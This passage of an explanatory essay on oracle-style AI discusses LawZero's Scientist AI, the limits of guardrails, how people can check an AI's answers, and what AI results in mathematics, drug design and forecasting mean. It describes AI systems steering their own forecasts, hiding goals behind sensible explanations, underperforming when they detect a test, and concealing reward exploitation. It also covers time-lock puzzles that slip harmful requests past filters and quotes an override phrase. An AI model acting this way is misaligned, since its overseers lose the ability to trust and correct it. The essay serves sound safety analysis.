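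If one random network in a billion is dangerous in the worst band (R_shell), and training makes dangerous networks at most 1,000 times more common (C_bad), then the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. That limit rises to 10% if C_bad is 100 million, and to 100% if C_bad is a billion, at which point the theorem gives no useful limit. A tiny R_shell is therefore reassuring only if C_bad is not enormous.

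The case for a tiny R_shell is that serious harm would usually take many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The Predictor might have to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of 100 healthy users, or 10,000 messages in all, to let the chatbot gradually harm them. If one Predictor in 100 would make any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000.

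However, errors in neural networks are often not independent. A network that had learned to treat friendly messages as harmless might make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason, and the fraction of such networks could be much closer to one in 100. The paper says that its figure is only illustrative and that its theorem doesn't assume independence. It also acknowledges that dangerous Predictors could be far more common than expected if the harmful errors barely affect the training error.

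The case for a modest C_bad is that training never receives a signal about consequences, so nothing points it towards the dangerous networks. It could still favour them by accident if being dangerous went along with something training rewards, such as general capability. The claim that C_bad is modest seems to me the weaker half of the argument. Almost no random network predicts anything well, and training is valuable because it finds the ones that do. The rarity of dangerous networks among random ones may therefore be little evidence that they are rare among trained ones.

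Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality, and they prove that the ideal Bayesian posterior meets their definition of having no stake. They assume that a Predictor with enough data and computing power would approach the posterior and understand statements as people intend them, and that some fixed C_bad exists. They argue informally that both factors are small, but they have not measured either one and say that neither can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could train many networks and search for dangerous ones with similar training errors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it, because a search could easily miss one network in a billion.

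The paper offers a simpler result for readers who doubt the argument about C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor would match the posterior, and the system would be as safe as a guardrail using the ideal probabilities. But even that guardrail might not be safe enough, because it checks one answer at a time. If each answer can nearly double the odds of harm, ten answers could together multiply them by almost 1,000. The paper suggests giving the system a total risk budget to spread over its answers, but leaves the details to future work.

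### What the bound leaves out

The bound covers only the danger that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse, honest mistakes, and agents that someone builds around the Predictor using the kind of loop described earlier.

They also exclude hazards missing from the data. If no record contains evidence that the Alzheimer's drug damages the liver, even the ideal posterior will underestimate that danger. Under the theorem, the posterior's own estimate of harm determines which Predictors count as dangerous, so this error would go undetected. A Predictor could therefore count as safe and still recommend a drug that injures thousands of people.

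Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero expect that access will need to be restricted and regulated to limit misuse. They suggest letting the public ask only whether statements are true, not what an expert would do in their place. Contextualisation may also make the system harder to trick. It would receive the message "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote those words, so the Predictor should not treat it as an instruction. Bengio and colleagues expect only partial protection, since an attacker might corrupt the training data or the software that does the contextualising.

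### Could it learn to steer anyway?

One objection to Scientist AI is that any system trained hard enough for accuracy will learn to make its own forecasts come true, like the footballer in LawZero's example who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

Bengio and colleagues reply that training never rewards the trick, and they are right about training itself. It is harder to know what the network will do once people start using it. A network that only reports probabilities and one that keeps its errors low by any available means would give identical answers about finished events, so developers can't tell from those answers which one they have.

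The proposed answer is that training must also include questions about the future, especially about harm, because a Predictor that steers outcomes would have to answer some of them wrongly. Those wrong answers would conflict with its other beliefs and raise its training error. This would probably catch a careless lie. But nobody can look up the correct answer to "How likely is harm if we release this forecast?", so training can only check whether the Predictor's answer fits with everything else it has learned. A consistent set of false answers would be much harder to detect.

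Another objection is that goals could arise by accident. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that neither a random network nor the ideal posterior has coherent goals, so any goals would have to appear somewhere in between. They think this is unlikely because pursuing a goal in a complicated world takes many coordinated choices, which a network probably wouldn't make by chance.

But training steers a network towards representing plans, motives and lies well, because it has to represent them to predict what people will do. The network may then contain much of the machinery that an agent needs, even though nobody rewarded it for using that machinery to choose its own answers. Bengio and colleagues are right that modelling a liar is different from lying. C_bad measures, among other things, how often training would turn the first into the second, and nobody knows its value.

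The Explainer provides some protection because it requires the system to put its reasoning into words that people can inspect. If an answer rests on a hidden plan, its explanation should look strange or fail to support it. The paper concedes that a network could hold beliefs that never reach the Explainer. In the worst case, the network would give sensible explanations for almost all its answers and steer only the ones that matter for safety.

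### Can a guardrail catch everything?

LawZero also wants to use the Predictor to check the actions of other companies' AI agents. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that such checks have limits.

Ball and colleagues' main theorem concerns filters that inspect a user's request before it reaches a more powerful model. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a large, predictable amount of computation to open. If a user locks a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle, the powerful model can run for long enough to open it, but a much faster filter can't. They prove that if these puzzles exist, then for some models no such filter can distinguish harmful requests from innocent ones. Filtering the model's answers can fail too. They show that for any model, there could be another model and a definition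 of harm such that no efficient filter can recognise the second model's harmful answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

These theorems show that such models can exist, though the paper acknowledges that the ones in its proofs are contrived. The theorems don't imply that filters usually fail, or that a given commercial model has this weakness. But the paper argues that contrived flaws often become real ones. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million through contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, by using a weakness that had looked purely theoretical.

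Ball and colleagues apply their results to Scientist AI. The 2025 proposal suggested that one Scientist AI could design experiments while a stronger one checked whether they were safe. Ball and colleagues object that the stronger one could still miss dangerous designs, and that it's unclear why a trustworthy Scientist AI would need a checker. They also say that a guardrail weaker than the agent it watches can't reliably block every harmful request, and ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent if the guardrail is equally capable.

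Companies already sell agents, so a guardrail could be useful even if its owner would never have built the agent. But the mathematical point still holds. LawZero's theorem doesn't contradict it, because the theorem concerns the Predictor's hidden goals and excludes deliberate attacks. A guardrail could refuse every request it can't fully interpret, but it would then block many harmless requests too.

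Lu and Bengio treat the Predictor as one layer of protection among several. For instance, before an agent installed a software patch, the Predictor would estimate whether the patch might interrupt an essential service. Other software would limit the agent's permissions, a separate monitor would watch its actions, and a person would approve the most serious decisions. If a harmful action gets past the Predictor, one of the other controls may still stop it.

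### What LawZero has built

By late 2026, LawZero had published much more about the design than about a working system. The July paper contains proofs and arguments but no experiments. It lists requirements for the contextualisation software, on which the rest of the design depends, but gives no finished algorithm. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's press release for the paper, says that the safety case rests on assumptions and that the team has proposed experiments to test them.

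The project started with $40 million from philanthropists, and LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million more. According to Soltys (2026), the new funding will pay for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership in Canada.

Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. How LawZero trains them will matter. According to the July paper, the Predictor should not start from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. Adapting one would be a useful experiment and probably much cheaper than training from scratch, but the result could inherit some of the implicit agency that Scientist AI is supposed to avoid.

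## How would people know that an answer is right?

An oracle with no stake in the outcome can still be wrong. If Scientist AI estimated that a drug had a 75% chance of working, the health ministry would have to decide whether to believe the estimate. The guardrail wouldn't help the ministry decide, because it estimates whether an answer is dangerous, not whether it is true. How well people can check an answer depends mostly on the question.

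### From proofs to policies

Formal proofs are the easiest answers to check. A mathematician can ask the oracle to write its proof in a formal language, so that a small program can check every step. An ordinary computer can run this program even if finding the proof takes a superintelligence, and computers already check proofs by AI systems this way. People still have to read the formal statement of the theorem to make sure the oracle proved what they wanted. The forum user frmsaul argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026) that people can give easily verified tasks even to an AI they don't trust.

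A design that people can test, such as a new drug, takes longer to check. A trial may last years and still be too small to reveal a rare side effect. If a side effect kills one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that it will kill no one in a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people.

People can check a forecast when its date arrives, but a single result is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If the oracle gives an event a 75% chance and it doesn't happen, the oracle may still have been right. People need many forecasts to check whether about three-quarters of the events rated at 75% happen. Even if the oracle were exactly right to give each of 100 independent events a 75% chance, the number that happened could vary widely, with about a 95% chance of falling between 67 and 83. A good record on next month's inflation is also little evidence that a forecast for 2090 is right.

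Advice on a policy that people will try only once is the hardest to check. Suppose the city council follows the oracle's advice to charge drivers to enter the centre, and traffic falls by 12%. A rise in petrol prices that year could also have caused the fall, and nobody can observe the same city without the charge. The council could make the advice easier to check by trying the charge in one district first and comparing it with the others, but a government deciding whether to go to war can't run a trial like this.

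Training by feedback also depends on people recognising correct answers, so an oracle may be least reliable on the questions where people are least able to notice its mistakes.

### Research with and without a score

Results from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) fit this worry. The study gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model chose the experiments, a separate coding program ran them, and the results were scored. The best human experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

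In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also used scored tasks. Their AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in other models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

Models do much worse when they have to judge research that nobody has carried out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. An AI wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The team kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of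 the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time and the worst agreed 41% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. Some of the models' mistakes had visible causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, Fable 5 scored 69%.

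*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, because nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. A model that disagreed with the experts might sometimes be right. Before the team filtered the judgments, experts who compared the same proposals agreed with each other only 53% of the time. A commenter in an online discussion of *TASTE* also doubted that the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

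Similarly, in social science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. For now, a health ministry has more reason to trust an AI's plan for testing a drug than its opinion on which disease to study.

### Checking a random sample

People can't check everything an oracle tells them. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom therefore proposed in 2012 that they check answers chosen at random. If the oracle is wrong with probability p, the chance that n random checks find no errors is:

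(1 − p)ⁿ

An oracle with an error rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 checks without a mistake, and one with a higher error rate has less. So if 1,000 checks turn up no errors, people can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, the limit after n checks without an error is 3/n, so showing that the error rate is below one in a million would take about three million checks without a mistake.

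Checking a random sample of answers works well for routine questions, where one error does about as much harm as another, but badly if the errors cluster in the few answers that matter most. Suppose an oracle answers 100,000 questions a year and gets 50 wrong, but thousands of lives depend on those 50. A random sample of 1,000 answers has about a 60% chance of missing all of them. The operators could check every important answer and sample only the rest, but many important answers concern policies that nobody can test.

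An oracle with goals might also behave well only when it expects a check. The operators can make this harder by waiting until the oracle has answered before they choose which answers to check. But the oracle may still know that people can test a claim about chemistry within a week, but not a claim about the next century.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, warn that models may deliberately underperform when they detect a test. They analysed the results of 192 language models on eight sets of safety questions, using a statistical method that estimates properties of each model and each question, such as the question's difficulty. This can reveal models that fail easy questions but pass hard ones. The method detected simple forms of deliberate underperformance. It would help less against an oracle that answered honestly whenever it suspected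 a check, because the oracle's test results would look normal.

### Does it know when it doesn't know?

An oracle that said when it didn't know the answer would save people some of this checking. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The rate comes from AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on a broad range of topics. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its highest effort setting, although only one model answered more of the questions correctly.

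A model can have broad knowledge without guessing this often. In the firm's October results, reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 but only 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the best overall score on the test at the time. For an earlier Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, the rate was 4%.

These figures leave out the questions a model gets right, so they are not error rates. Suppose one oracle answers 80% of a ministry's questions correctly, gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest, and declines to answer the others. It answers about 92% of the questions, and 87% of its answers are right. A second oracle answers only 70% correctly but gives wrong answers to just 4% of the rest. It answers about 71% of the questions, and 98% of its answers are right. The second oracle gives fewer correct answers, but the ministry can rely more on the answers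 it gives.

Developers can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. A model that is right with probability p gains from guessing only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). If wrong answers lose no points, the model should always guess. If they lose 9 points, it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. In the overall index from Artificial Analysis (2026), accuracy on the AA-Omniscience test counts for 10% of the total and avoiding guesses for 5%, so a developer who wants a high ranking still has more to gain from accuracy.

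A model can also fail at something it knows how to do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96–98% right on a single try, but when each had to be right on repeated tries and on every variant in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. The best result was 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes it to GPT-6.2 Astra.

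The test was built from questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. Still, an oracle that can design a drug might misread a chart from the trial. The results also suggest an easy check: ask the same question several times in different words. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but the oracle may also make the same mistake each time.

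### When several oracles agree

People could instead ask several oracles built by different companies. If the oracles make mistakes independently, agreement is strong evidence that the answer is right. Suppose each of three oracles gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. All three will be right 72.9% of the time and all three will be wrong 0.1% of the time, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 0.14%.

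Now suppose that half of each oracle's mistakes come from a misconception that all three share. Each is still wrong 10% of the time, but on 5% of questions they all give the same wrong answer. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is nearly 6%, about 40 times higher. Adding a fourth oracle with the same misconception wouldn't reduce that chance.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people and language models on everyday reasoning and found that different models made remarkably similar errors, even on questions where the failure looked like a quirk of one model. This is unsurprising, since companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. If that text contains a popular but mistaken theory of Alzheimer's disease, three oracles may all repeat it to the ministry.

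Oracles that differ in their data and training methods would give more independent answers. For example, a system trained only on measurements might not repeat an error that another had learned from textbooks. Even when oracles are not independent, their disagreements are useful because people can see which answers to check more closely.

### Setting two AIs against each other

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having AIs debate each other. Two systems defend different answers and attack each other's arguments. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. The judge needn't understand the whole subject if the debaters can narrow their dispute to something the judge can check. Suppose one AI tells the ministry that a drug is safe because it worked in nine trials, and the other replies that patients died in a tenth trial. The judge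 then only has to find out whether the tenth trial took place.

In theory, debate lets a judge settle many more problems. A judge with limited time who sees only one side's argument can confirm answers to problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check. If both debaters argue perfectly, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class. PSPACE includes working out which player can force a win in many board games. The judge can't examine every possible game, but each debater can point to the move where the other went wrong.

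Real debaters may not find that move. Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater could make a long argument that neither its opponent nor the judge could fault at any particular step. A judge may also prefer the more persuasive speaker. If both AIs share a misconception, neither will challenge it.

Experiments have had encouraging results when judges had reliable evidence to check. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. The debaters could quote the text, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

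A superintelligent debater would have a much larger advantage over its judge. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues used games between language models to estimate how well weaker AIs could supervise stronger ones. They considered a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, at which a chess player would win about ten points for every one their opponent won. They estimated that supervision across that gap would succeed about 52% of the time in debate, but only 10% when the task was to find a flaw deliberately hidden in code. Success became less likely as the gap grew.

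The researchers in *TASTE* also discussed their disagreements in pairs, which gives some evidence about how much talking helps people judge hard questions. Among judgments they held with strong confidence, agreement with researchers outside the conversation rose from 59% before the discussions to 68% afterward, but across all judgments it fell from 53% to 49%. Baig and colleagues report that some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. Discussion can easily clear up a misreading, but it can't establish whether an untested technique would work.

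### Getting an oracle to report what it knows

The oracle may sometimes already contain the information that people need. If it has worked out that a drug is dangerous, the ministry would want the answer to mention this, even if nobody asked about that particular danger. Researchers call the problem of getting such information out of the oracle "eliciting latent knowledge".

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explained the difficulty in 2021 with an imaginary vault, where an AI guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the AI may represent the theft internally, but people watching the video will see nothing wrong. People could train a second program, called a reporter, to translate the AI's knowledge into plain answers, and reward it for correct answers in cases where they know the truth.

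But a reporter that reports what the AI knows would earn the same reward as one that reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading, and people can't mark those cases correctly. Scientist AI's Predictor faces a similar problem if it learns to treat "X is true" as meaning "experts say X".

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then tested whether four teams of investigators could discover what it was hiding. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed could talk to the model but couldn't inspect its internals or training data.

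Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a detector that looks for deception in a model's internal activations. It caught 95–99% of deceptive replies when they set it to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, but they still considered it too weak to be a robust defence. At that rate, an oracle that gave a million honest answers would set off about 10,000 false alarms, and people would have to sort through all of them to find a few lies.

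In both experiments, the researchers knew the truth, so they could tell whether their methods had found it. Eliciting latent knowledge is hardest when only the AI knows the answer. In 2026, Chen and colleagues still listed it among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike the measurable faults that their agents reduced. One partial test would be to ask the oracle about facts that people will soon learn, such as the result of a drug trial already under way, and check the extracted answer once the result comes in. But a method that passed could still fail on questions whose answers people can never check.

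## Which hard problems are solved once the answer is known?

Even if people could trust every answer an oracle gave, the oracle's value would depend on what they still had to do once they had the answer. A mathematician who receives a proof may have nothing left to do, but a health ministry that receives the formula for a drug has years of work ahead. The table sorts problems by the work that remains.

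| What remains after a correct answer | Example | What the oracle would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Is this mathematical conjecture true? | A proof |
| Building and testing | Which molecule would slow Alzheimer's disease? | A formula and instructions for making it |
| Changing what many people do | How can a country reduce lung cancer? | Advice to smoke less, and ways to help people quit |
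| Agreeing on what the problem is | What should a city do about its traffic? | Predictions about each policy |

Even when the answer is known, changing what people do can take decades, as it did with smoking and lung cancer. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. About 42% of American adults smoked the following year, and the figure took more than half a century to fall to around 12%. An oracle could have confirmed the finding in 1964, when tobacco companies disputed it, but smokers would still have had to quit, and many who accepted the finding found that hard.

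Most problems need several kinds of work, and a clever answer can sometimes replace a hard kind with an easier one. A town with contaminated water could try to persuade every household to boil it, or it could add chlorine at the waterworks. An oracle that found more solutions like chlorination would help even with problems that seem to depend on people's habits.

### Wicked problems

The last row of the table comes from *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), by Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley. They called such problems "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil. They contrasted these with "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves, where everyone can tell what the task is and when it is done.

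A city's traffic has most of the features they listed. The council can't state the problem without favouring a solution. If the problem is too many cars, the solution is to charge drivers; if it's too few buses, to buy more; and if it's that people can't afford to live near their jobs, to build housing. Traffic is also never finally solved, so the council stops working on it when it runs out of money, time or patience.

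A policy has no final test either, because its effects keep spreading. A new road might shorten journeys for five years and then encourage people to move further out. A council also can't build a motorway through a neighbourhood as a trial, because it couldn't restore the neighbourhood afterwards. People judge the result as better or worse depending on what they care about, whereas a mathematician would judge a proof right or wrong.

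Rittel and Webber drew the line between tame and wicked problems too sharply. Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre for about seven months in 2006, then ended the charge and held a referendum on whether to bring it back. Traffic into the centre had fallen by about a fifth during the trial, and voters in the city approved the charge. So people can experiment with some social policies, although this trial also changed residents' opinions of the charge.

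An oracle could have predicted the fall in traffic, and people could have checked it. But it could not have correctly answered whether quieter streets were worth the burden on drivers until somebody decided how to weigh the two.

### Mathematics in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis is nearly the opposite of a wicked problem. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859. It is a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Before anyone had a proof, mathematicians had written an exact statement of it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with the company's model Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was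 correct and that it proved the statement already written in Lean.

Nobody had to build anything or change their habits for the answer to take effect. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that hundreds of papers and books had explored what would follow if the hypothesis were true. Their conclusions no longer depend on an unproved assumption.

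A month earlier, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had each refuted the exponential time hypothesis, an important assumption in computer science. It concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which is like choosing which of n guests to invite to a party, subject to many rules that each mention three people, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bo, or leave out Cy". Trying every possible guest list takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about a trillion for 40 guests. Much better methods exist, but under the hypothesis the number of steps would still grow exponentially with n. For some fixed number c greater than zero, every method would need at least 2^(cn) steps.

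The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the refutation in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out constants and smaller factors, OpenAI's method takes about this many steps:

2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any fixed c. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard. Those arguments no longer support their conclusions, which may still be true.

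An oracle's answer can settle a question completely without making any practical difference. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the faster version of OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2^266). In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the methods people already use.

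The result on matrix multiplication is similar. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps by the method taught in school, and researchers had spent decades reducing the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. In October, OpenAI released a method with an exponent of 2.25, or 9/4, along with hundreds of other results. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the company followed it in November with a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. This rules out the exponent of 2 that many researchers had expected to find. For tables with 10,000 rows, n³ is a trillion, n^2.37 is about three billion and n^2.25 is one billion. But these figures leave out constant factors, which made earlier record-holding methods too slow to use.

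### Did an oracle do this?

All these results reached people as text, but the systems that wrote it worked in different ways. OpenAI's October release, which included the faster matrix multiplication, is the closest match to an oracle. Quanta Magazine reported that most of those results came from a single prompt, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) credits the discovery about the exponential time hypothesis to an internal Claude model.

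The Riemann proof looks more like a collaboration. Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* suggests that this result, unlike other recent AI proofs, needed his expertise. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". OpenAI took a different approach to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reports that the company used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, equivalent to one agent working nonstop for a century.

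A model writing 17 million lines of Lean, the length of the Riemann proof, would almost certainly need to run the proof checker while writing. That would make it an agent inside the computer, but it would not need a laboratory, a bank account or access to other people's machines. In principle, a model on an isolated computer with a proof checker could have produced all of these results. It is less clear whether a model that could only write down an answer would have found them.

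In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned of an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Nothing like that happened when Alpöge and Claude found a proof, but this is only mildly reassuring, since they needed no more computers than they had. Williams quotes a much darker reaction from Yudkowsky, who called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

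Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, and for them much work remains. Alpöge said that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's short summary reads as if an insane person wrote it, and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. OpenAI calls its own manuscripts "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. The work can go quickly when a result is short enough. Two researchers had posted simpler proofs within days of the 3-SAT announcement.

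AI doesn't succeed at every problem of this kind. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it was given in the October batch. Another problem is still open: whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A practical method for solving all such problems quickly would once have transformed scheduling, design and many other fields. But Fortnow now struggles to name a real-world use for one, apart from breaking codes, that people can't already manage by other means. If he is right, faster calculation alone will do little to solve the remaining hard problems.

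### From a molecule to a medicine

A protein design has to be tested in a laboratory to find out whether it works. Many drugs are proteins that attach, or bind, to a chosen target in the body. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on these designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets.

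About 11% of the designs bound, according to a summary of a *Nature* report by UA.News (2026). That rate is high enough for a laboratory, which can test many designs, though a mathematician would have no use for a proof with an 11% chance of being right. If each design succeeds independently, the chance that at least one of 20 will bind is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 90%. The task suits an oracle well because the model only has to provide a list of sequences, which people can then make and test.

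Binding is an early step, however. A protein that binds to its target may still break down in the blood, fail to reach the right organ, trigger an immune reaction or have no effect on the disease. Researchers have to test it in cells, in animals and then in people.

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, three for discovery and seven for everything else. An oracle that made discovery instant would cut the total to seven years, making the process only about 1.4 times as fast. In general, if discovery takes a fraction f of the total time, making it instant speeds up the process by a factor of 1/(1 − f). To make the process ten times as fast, people would also have to cut the other seven years to one.

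Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it in December. Once the design was known, testing and manufacturing still took eleven months, even with enormous funding and the urgency of a pandemic.

The calculation measures how long one drug takes, not how many drugs people get. Suppose a country can run 100 sets of trials at once, each lasting seven years, and one drug in ten succeeds, so it gets ten new drugs in that time. If an oracle chose candidates of which half succeeded, the country would get 50, although each would still take seven years.

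Better drugs can also shorten trials. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size, so a drug that works three times as well needs roughly a ninth as many. Moderna's vaccine was so effective that the first 95 Covid cases in its main trial were nearly enough to show that it worked, because 90 of them were in people who had received a placebo. Alzheimer's trials are harder to shorten because the disease develops over years. The main trials of recent drugs followed patients for about 18 months to find a modest slowing of the disease. Even if a drug worked perfectly, its trial would have to last until the untreated patients got worse.

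### Can AI foresee what society will do?

Answers to questions about society are harder to test, but forecasting contests provide some evidence. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026).

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) more carefully compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

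AI has improved very quickly at forecasting and now roughly matches the best people, whereas in mathematics it has proved theorems that nobody had been able to prove. The tie in forecasting fits two explanations. One is that forecasting has a ceiling. If an event really has a 70% chance of happening, nobody can do better than say "70%", and a superintelligence would be surprised as often as a good human forecaster. The other is that AI is still improving at forecasting and will soon overtake the best people.

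Contest questions also have exact wording and a date when somebody will look up the answer, so they are tame by Rittel and Webber's standard. Most are about what will happen, but the council needs to compare what would happen with and without a charge. A good contest score is therefore a reason to listen to an AI's advice on traffic, but it doesn't measure how good that advice is.

### How fast could answers change the world?

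In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. He lists several limits on even a very capable AI. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, some fields lack data, and some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Legal restrictions, institutions and people's reluctance to change also slow progress, and no AI can break the laws of physics.

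Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe many of the same obstacles in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat inventing an AI method, developing useful products and people's adoption of those products as separate steps. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners first had to rearrange the buildings and retrain the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

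People disagree about how firm these obstacles are. Amodei thinks AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He expects the obstacles to slow AI badly at first, and AI then to find ways around most of them, for example by inventing better experiments or drugs that need smaller trials. He also argues that scientists often miss discoveries that are already within reach. They had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. An oracle that pointed out such connections would save decades without running any experiments.

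Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic and social effects to take decades. In their view, a better model doesn't make a hospital reorganise any faster, and people learn to use a technology safely mainly by using it.

Amodei's boldest claims are about discovery, and he is less confident that the benefits will reach poor countries quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor write mostly about adoption. Both accounts could be right if AI produced a century's worth of treatments in a decade and most patients then waited another 20 years to receive them. Amodei's AI would also be more active than an oracle. It would design experiments and run them by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do. An oracle could only tell people what to do, so it would be slower wherever people were the bottleneck.

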